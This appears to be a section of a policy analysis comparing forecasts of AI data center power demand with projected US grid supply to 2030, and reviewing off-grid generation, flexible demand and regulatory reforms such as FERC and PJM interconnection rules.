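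Gartner's estimate for 2025 agrees well with the chip count. The chips sold by the middle of that year needed about 15 GW, including servers and networking. Gartner's 95 TWh is an average of 11 GW, or 71% of that capacity, and Epoch AI estimates that AI data centers typically use 60 to 80% of their capacity. Gartner's disagreement with RAND is therefore about later years. Gartner expects growth in AI servers' electricity consumption to fall from 84% in 2026 to about a third a year after 2027.

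Gartner's forecast also allows for parts shortages and for delayed or canceled projects, and the firm says that a lack of power already constrains AI capacity. RAND estimated how much power the chips would need, while Gartner estimates how much electricity data centers will actually use. A lower number from Gartner may therefore reflect the shortage RAND warned about, so it is weak evidence that the chips would have needed less power.

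Two other estimates are also well below RAND's. According to EconoTimes' *AI Data-Center Capacity Set to Nearly Double as Grid Limits Tighten* (2026), the property company JLL expects capacity at all data centers to grow from 103 GW to 200 GW by 2030. In an overview for Epoch AI, *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky (2026) extrapolates to 100 GW for American AI data centers in 2030. If the United States has between half and 72% of the world's AI capacity, that means 140 to 200 GW worldwide.

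### Forecasts from construction schedules

Goldman Sachs bases its forecast on a database of individual American data centers, with their permits, construction status and satellite images, and discounts the developers' schedules. In the past, about 72% of the data centers due to open within a year did so on time. Goldman Sachs assumes 60% for the coming year and 50% over two years, because developers run short of equipment and labor and often apply in several regions before building in one.

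Goldman Sachs expects the power used by American data centers to rise from 31 GW in 2025 to 66 GW in 2027. The 66 GW is close to RAND's 68 GW only by coincidence, because Goldman Sachs's figure is the average draw of all American data centers, while RAND's is capacity for AI worldwide. An average draw of 66 GW corresponds to about 95 GW of capacity used at 70%.

The additions make a fairer comparison. Goldman Sachs forecasts that American data centers will add 13.6 GW in 2026 and 36.3 GW in 2027, about 50 GW together. These figures seem to include the discount already, because the 2.2 GW that opened in the first quarter of 2026 and the discounted 11.5 GW for the rest of the year add up to almost exactly the 2026 figure. RAND projected 47 GW of new AI capacity worldwide over the same two years. Gartner expects conventional servers to use hardly any more electricity, so most of the new American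 capacity should be for AI, and the United States alone could supply most of what RAND projected. That depends heavily on 2027, when the country would have to open more than four times as much capacity as in 2025.

| Forecast | What it covers | Published figure | Electricity per year (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | AI data centers, world, 2030 | 327 GW of capacity | 2,000 |
| Gartner | All data centers, world, 2030 | Over 1,200 TWh | Over 1,200 |
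| JLL | All data centers, world, 2030 | 200 GW of capacity | 880–1,230 |
| IEA | All data centers, world, 2030 | 950 TWh | 950 |
| Goldman Sachs | All data centers, United States, 2027 | 66 GW average draw | 580 |

The conversions assume that AI data centers use 70% of their capacity and that data centers in general use 50 to 70%. These assumptions make a large difference even to estimates for the present. Gartner puts American data centers' use at 204 TWh in 2026, an average of 23 GW, while Goldman Sachs's figures for the end of 2025 and of 2026 average 36 GW. The two would agree if Goldman Sachs had assumed 45% use instead of 70%. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* finds that worldwide estimates based on installed capacity are also sensitive to how much of it the forecaster thinks is in use.

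### The skeptics

Jonathan Koomey and Zachary Schmidt, who study the electricity use of computing, warn that forecasters have badly overestimated it before. In 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills predicted in *Forbes* that the digital economy would use half of US electricity within a decade. In 2010 data centers used about 2% of US electricity.

Many of the old forecasts proved too high because computers became more efficient, but efficiency gains don't lower a projection based on chip counts, as RAND's is. RAND's starting point has also held up, whereas Huber and Mills greatly overstated how much electricity computers used at the time. The old forecasts' failure is still a reason to doubt RAND's figures for later years, because RAND extended a growth rate from a boom for six years, and a boom can end for reasons that chip counts can't predict.

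London Economics International objected that American utilities' forecasts would absorb more than 90% of the world's new chips. Duplicate grid requests can inflate those forecasts, since a company can request power for the same project in several states. They can't inflate RAND's number, which is based on chips, because each chip can be installed only once.

The consultancy's own estimate, 63 GW of new capacity worldwide from 2025 through 2030, would contradict RAND's forecast if it were right. But by the middle of 2026, a year and a half into that six-year period, chip makers had already sold AI chips that need 30 to 36 GW, about half the estimated total.

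Forecasters have recently tended to raise their estimates. In April 2025, BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, expected American data centers to need about 78 GW in 2035. James (2026) reports in *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035* that the firm raised this to 106 GW in December and to 194 GW in July 2026. A 2.5-fold increase in 15 months mainly shows how uncertain demand in 2035 is. Even the highest of the three forecasts, which covers all data centers, is only a little above the 164 GW that American AI data centers alone would need in 2030 if the country had half of RAND's worldwide total.

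## Whether the power can be supplied, and what policy should do

RAND warns that if AI needs more power than the United States can supply in time, American companies may build their data centers abroad. The country would then lose part of its lead in computing, and its most capable models would be easier to steal. According to TweakTown's summary of the report, slow permits and power shortages at home would drive companies out.

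Connecting data centers and power plants to the grid can take years. In Northern Virginia, home to the cluster known as Data Center Alley, the utility quotes a wait of more than seven years to connect a data center of over 100 MW, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) post *America May Not Need a Massive Energy Build-Out* (2025). New power plants usually take four to six years to connect, according to *Build AI in America* (2025), a policy paper by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. New transmission lines have taken more than ten years on average since 2005, while the data center itself takes up to two.

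Regulators cause only part of the delay, because a faster permit doesn't shorten the wait for a gas turbine. Manufacturers quote four to seven years for new turbines, and transformers and circuit breakers often have backlogs of several years, according to *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026).

### How much reliable power is coming

RAND later examined the supply side and, according to TechRepublic, found plans for about 300 GW of new American capacity by 2030. Of this, 151 GW would feed the public grid (front-of-the-meter), and users would generate the other 149 GW on their own sites (behind-the-meter). RAND expects these plans to yield only 82 GW of net available capacity, with 33 GW on the grid and 49 GW on site. This measure counts the new capacity that developers will build and that will be reliable at peak demand, minus the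 capacity lost when plants close.

TechRepublic names the deductions but doesn't give their sizes, though other RAND figures allow a rough estimate for the grid. Delaying half of the scheduled plant retirements would add 22 GW, so all the retirements together must subtract about 44 GW. The grid therefore gains about 77 GW before retirements, about half of the 151 GW on paper.

Most of the missing half is probably capacity that planners can't count on when demand is highest. They give each type of plant an accreditation factor, the share of its rated output that they expect it to deliver at those hours. The factor is high for gas plants and batteries but low for solar panels where demand peaks after sunset.

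The other deduction is for projects that developers never finish. RAND calculates that raising all completion rates by one percentage point would add 5 GW, so the full list of proposed projects must contain about 500 GW of reliable capacity. That is more than three times the 151 GW, which suggests that RAND had already excluded most of the likely failures from that figure.

The result depends on how many power plants close. The Energy Department expects plants with 104 GW of capacity to close by 2030, according to the Houston news site EnergyCapital HTX. If they all do, the grid could have less reliable capacity in 2030 than it has now.

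For on-site plants, RAND counts only what reduces peak demand on the grid, which leaves a third of the planned 149 GW.

AI won't get all of the 82 GW, because factories, vehicles and heating will need some of it. Much of it will also be in the wrong place. RAND found that most of the planned grid additions are in ERCOT, the grid that covers most of Texas, while other regions gain little or lose capacity after retirements. Demand in Texas is also growing. Howland (2026), in *445 GW — mainly solar, storage — to come online by 2030*, reports that the consultancy ICF expects 445 GW of new capacity nationwide by 2030, mostly solar and storage. But ICF expects no room for further demand growth after 2027 in either ERCOT or PJM, the grid operator whose territory includes Northern Virginia.

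The 82 GW is half of the 164 GW that American AI data centers might need in 2030 under RAND's projection. BloombergNEF's forecast is lower. It expects American data centers of all kinds to need about 118 GW in 2030, according to Walton (2026), in *BNEF chip-based model pegs US data center demand at 207 GW*. That is roughly 80 GW more than Goldman Sachs counted for 2025, and the increase would use up nearly all of RAND's 82 GW.

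The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, did a separate audit and is somewhat more optimistic about supply. It expects about 118 GW to be available at peak by 2030, against growth in peak demand of 103 to 197 GW from all users. The country would have 15 GW to spare in the best case and be 79 GW short in the worst.

RAND was right that the grid probably can't supply firm power to every data center by 2030. This shortfall limits AI only if companies can't get power in other ways.

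### Paying for speed

CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* treats electricity as the tightest constraint on American computing capacity. Epoch AI argued in December 2025 that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. The best argument for Epoch AI's view is that AI companies can afford very expensive electricity.

Newkirk and colleagues model data centers with 100,000 H100 chips. Each chip draws about 1 kW on average, including cooling, and rents for $2.40 an hour. Grid power at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour would cost 2.5% of that rent. Off-grid solar power with batteries in West Texas costs 27 cents per kilowatt-hour, more than four times as much, but that is still only about 11% of the rent.

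If the chips sit idle for a year waiting for the grid, their owner forgoes $2.1 billion in rent. That is about eleven times the extra cost of the solar power, which is about $184 million a year.

Newkirk and colleagues apply this reasoning to locations across the continental United States. They assume that solar panels and batteries take two years to build, a gas plant about four, and a grid connection between two and a half and five, depending on the state. They add the value of the computing lost to these delays to the cost of the electricity. On electricity cost alone, the grid is usually cheapest. With delays included, solar with batteries is cheapest in 85% of locations and the grid in the other 15%, such as East Texas and Georgia, where power is cheap and connections take about three years. If gas plants take three years, solar with batteries is cheapest in only 55% of locations and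 gas in 35%.

The 85% is probably too high. Charging the full rent for every idle hour assumes that the company already owns the chips. A company that expects to wait can buy them later, and then it loses only the profit on them. At the median location, solar beats the grid only if an hour of chip time is worth at least $1.61, and the profit could easily be less than that. The model also uses the grid waiting times of power plants, which may differ from those of data centers. The quoted wait in Northern Virginia is longer than any in the model.

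The cost of solar power depends mostly on the longest cloudy spell, which the batteries have to cover. Power would cost 21 cents at a site in Colorado and 61 cents at one in foggy northern California, even though both get the same annual sunlight. A constant 1 GW load would also need at least 26 square miles of panels, at the 4.17 acres per megawatt that Newkirk and colleagues assume and with panels that average a quarter of their rated output.

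Developers have mostly chosen gas for on-site power. Renewables have played an "extremely limited role" there, according to BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026), because they need more land and can't run on demand. The shortage of large turbines hasn't stopped developers from using gas, as they have turned to smaller engines and fuel cells from companies such as Wärtsilä and Bloom Energy. In the SemiAnalysis study *US Grid Constraints*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026) say that bypassing the turbine makers proved far easier than many had feared. They expect on-site power to supply well over half of new American data centers from 2028.

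These analysts also expect the country to add 21 GW of data centers in 2026 and 84 GW in 2030. If annual additions grow at a constant rate in between, they total about 236 GW over the five years, nearly three times RAND's net available capacity. This total is not a forecast of supply, because the equipment still has to be made, but the analysts do not expect the grid to set the limit.

### Using the grid outside peak hours

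Utilities build a grid to meet demand in the few hours a year when it is highest, so much of the grid's capacity is idle the rest of the time. A data center that cuts its power use during those peak hours can use the idle capacity without requiring a new power plant.

According to CFR, researchers at Duke University estimated that the existing power system could take about 100 GW of new demand if new data centers gave up 0.5% of the electricity they would otherwise use in a year. The data centers would typically reduce their draw by a quarter for two hours at a time, for fewer than 200 hours a year. During those hours, they could use batteries or generators, or postpone some of the computing.

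RAND's 82 GW is based on the assumption that data centers never do this, so much of the 100 GW would be additional. Together the two would exceed the 164 GW in RAND's projection, though other customers will use some of this power. But the Duke figure is a total for whole regional grids, and a grid with spare capacity may still lack a line that can carry 1 GW to a particular site. Varun Sivaram, who wrote the CFR post, also founded a company that sells software for this purpose. Still, data centers would give up only half a percent of a year's electricity to avoid a wait of several years.

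### Whether AI has moved abroad

There seems to be no public count of how much capacity American companies have moved abroad for lack of power. Indirect evidence suggests the amount is small. Most of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States, and the largest known sites are there. Epoch AI reported in April 2026 that OpenAI's Stargate project had one American site in operation and six more under construction, and projected that the seven sites would together exceed 9 GW by 2029.

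Companies also build abroad to be near customers or because foreign investors pay for it, so even a long list of foreign sites wouldn't prove that companies went abroad for power. The Gulf states are an obvious alternative because they have plenty of energy and capital, but war has made the region riskier, and Epoch AI warned that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could disrupt Gulf investment in AI. Still, it is too early to dismiss RAND's concern, because companies may not have chosen locations yet for sites that open in 2029, and most of the growth RAND projects comes after 2027.

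The security argument is harder to test, because so little computing has moved abroad. A data center that runs a model needs a copy of its weights, the numbers that encode what the model learned in training, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. A host government controls the police, the courts and perhaps the power supply, and could demand access to the building or seize it. However, hackers can reach weights over a network in any country, so keeping data centers at home removes only some of the risk. A company that builds in a friendly country still controls its chips from day to day. Losing that control would matter most to the United States in a crisis, when the host government might decide who uses the chips.

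China shows that ample power isn't enough to lead in AI. According to Anthropic, China added more than 400 GW of generating capacity in 2024, compared with several dozen in the United States, and its construction permits typically take three to six months. The Chinese total overstates the difference because it includes a lot of solar and wind power, which RAND's method would discount heavily. Even so, ruima's *AI’s Bottleneck Is Power. The US and China Feel It Differently* cites an estimate by the bank Macquarie that China's AI sector will need only 1 to 5% as much power through 2030 as the country added in the past five years, compared with 50 to 70% for the United States.

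The United States still has far more AI computing power than China, which lacks advanced chips, partly because of American export controls. China's surplus of electricity would become a much greater advantage if it could make or buy enough of these chips.

### What reforms could add

RAND's *What Is Blocking U.S. Power Expansion for AI* (2026) lists 66 barriers to new power capacity, drawn from the literature and from experts. It then narrows the list to the 17 that reforms could plausibly remove by 2030 with federal help, and sorts these into four groups.

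| Area of reform | What would change | Capacity gained by 2030 (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| Interconnection | New plants could share existing grid connections or take over those of retired plants | 65–130 |
| Supplemental generation | Backup and on-site generators could support the grid in emergencies | 11–106 |
| Permitting | Agencies would review similar projects together and open federal land | 16–54 |
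| Transmission | Operators would use sensors and software to carry more power on existing lines | 0–7 or more |

The total is 92 to 297 GW. Interconnection accounts for about 70% of the low figure but less than half of the high one, because the gain from supplemental generation is very uncertain. Interconnection can add this much power because many power plants rarely use their full connection. For example, a battery next to a solar farm can send out power after dark over the same line, without waiting for a new connection study.

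Both totals are simple sums, although RAND says that the barriers are linked and that faster permits achieve little while the interconnection queue remains full. The estimates also leave little time to write new rules, since RAND published them in June 2026. Even the low total would bring net available capacity to 174 GW, slightly more than AI alone would need in RAND's projection.

RAND estimates that grid operators could gain up to 64 GW by connecting projects with high accreditation factors first, mainly batteries and gas plants. Combining all solar and wind farms with storage could add up to 30 GW.

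### Permits and federal land

The January report, which made the original projection, suggested simplifying permits for power plants and transmission lines. Two months later, three of its contributors, Mahmood, Pilz and Heim, helped write a comment to the White House on the planned federal AI strategy. *Possible Options for Unlocking and Securing U.S. Energy for AI Production* (Mahmood, Byrd and colleagues, 2025) treats energy capacity as key to American competitiveness.

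Anthropic has a more detailed plan, which would benefit the company as a large buyer of computing. It wants the government to lease land belonging to the Defense and Energy Departments, where developers could avoid state and local zoning. Under the plan, a single environmental review could cover many data centers. The Energy Department could join transmission projects, which would let the projects bypass lengthy state approvals, and the government could order utilities to connect a project if national security required it.

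Anthropic based these proposals on an estimate that American AI would need at least 50 GW by 2028, including 5 GW for a single training run. The total is plausible, but the largest site under construction for 2028 will need less than 3 GW, so a 5 GW run would have to span several sites.

Federal land is useful for data centers only where power is available. RAND's *Evaluating Potential Artificial Intelligence Energy Capacity at Different Data Center Sites* (2026) assesses 17 Energy Department sites, two private data centers and three retired plants, and finds moderate potential at most of them. Pantex, a federal site in Texas, is among the best. Old power plants may be more useful because they already have grid connections. *Accelerating Large-Scale Grid Infrastructure Projects to Win the AI Race* (Arciniegas Rueda, Bain and colleagues, 2025) names the Rockport plant in Indiana as the most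 feasible single site, with an estimated 4.2 GW of firm capacity, about half of what RAND projected for one training run in 2030.

### Bills, emissions and overbuilding

A large new customer can lower everyone else's bills by sharing the fixed costs of the grid, or raise them if the utility has to build new plants and lines. *The truth about data centers and electricity prices* (Roberts, 2026) cites estimates by the Brattle Group, a consultancy, that range from a 6% cut in other customers' rates to a 9% increase. Most of the difference depends on regulators' choices, such as whether a data center has to pay a minimum bill. A report by Virginia's state legislature found that data center growth could cost a typical household $37 a month.

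People across the political spectrum support making data centers pay for their own power. The conservative America First Policy Institute argues in *Powering America's Future with Affordable, Reliable Electricity* that large customers should "build, bring, or buy the power they need". But data centers that supply their own power usually use gas. BloombergNEF estimates that if developers built every on-site gas plant they have announced, the added emissions would equal 10% of the American power sector's total in 2025. Developers often describe these plants as temporary, but the owner of a paid-off gas plant has little reason to close it once the data center connects to the grid.

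The Union of Concerned Scientists, an environmental advocacy group, worries that utilities will build power plants nobody needs. Developers keep many of their plans secret. In *To Build a Reliable and Affordable Grid, We Need Better Data*, Sattler (2026) argues that utilities working from poor information may build expensive fossil-fuel plants and charge households for them. Duplicate requests for the same project make this more likely. The risk is greatest for plants on the public grid, since a company that builds its own plant bears more of the loss.

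*Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, covers electricity use, grid capacity, household bills and reliability. It proposes making data centers useful to the grid through flexible demand and the reuse of their heat. The proposal addresses bills and overbuilding well, because a data center that uses less power at peak hours doesn't need a new plant built for those hours. It is less convincing on emissions, since a flexible data center still uses electricity all year, and some will cover the peak hours with gas or diesel generators.

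### What had changed by late 2026

An executive order of July 2025 was meant to speed up federal permits. But as rokosbas points out in *The Real AI Bottleneck*, such an order can do little about the queue for grid connections or local land-use disputes.

In June 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate transmission, ordered the regional grid operators to fix their rules for large customers but did not go as far as the Trump administration wanted, according to *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026). Commissioner David LaCerte said FERC would dictate the solutions if the operators failed to act, according to *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision* (Howland, 2026).

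Some rules for flexible demand are already in force. FERC has approved a service that lets SPP, the grid operator for much of the central United States, connect large customers without guaranteeing them power at all times. Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid* also lists a growing number of state tariffs for large loads. A Texas law lets ERCOT order big users to switch to backup generators or reduce their load in an emergency. Texas has also begun to study connection requests in batches, though BloombergNEF finds no evidence yet that this helps.

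PJM has had more trouble. In October, FERC rejected most of its plan, which would have let it cut off large customers that had not brought matching new generation, because the plan intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). The same month, the Energy Department urged PJM to track delayed and canceled projects so that the customers responsible for new power plants would pay for them (Howland, 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*).

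In November, PJM proposed studying new power plants and large customers together in a one-year review, according to *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026). Other operators filed rules on flexible demand and on customers who bring their own capacity. A one-year review would be much shorter than the current waits, but it would not reduce the time needed to build the required lines and plants.
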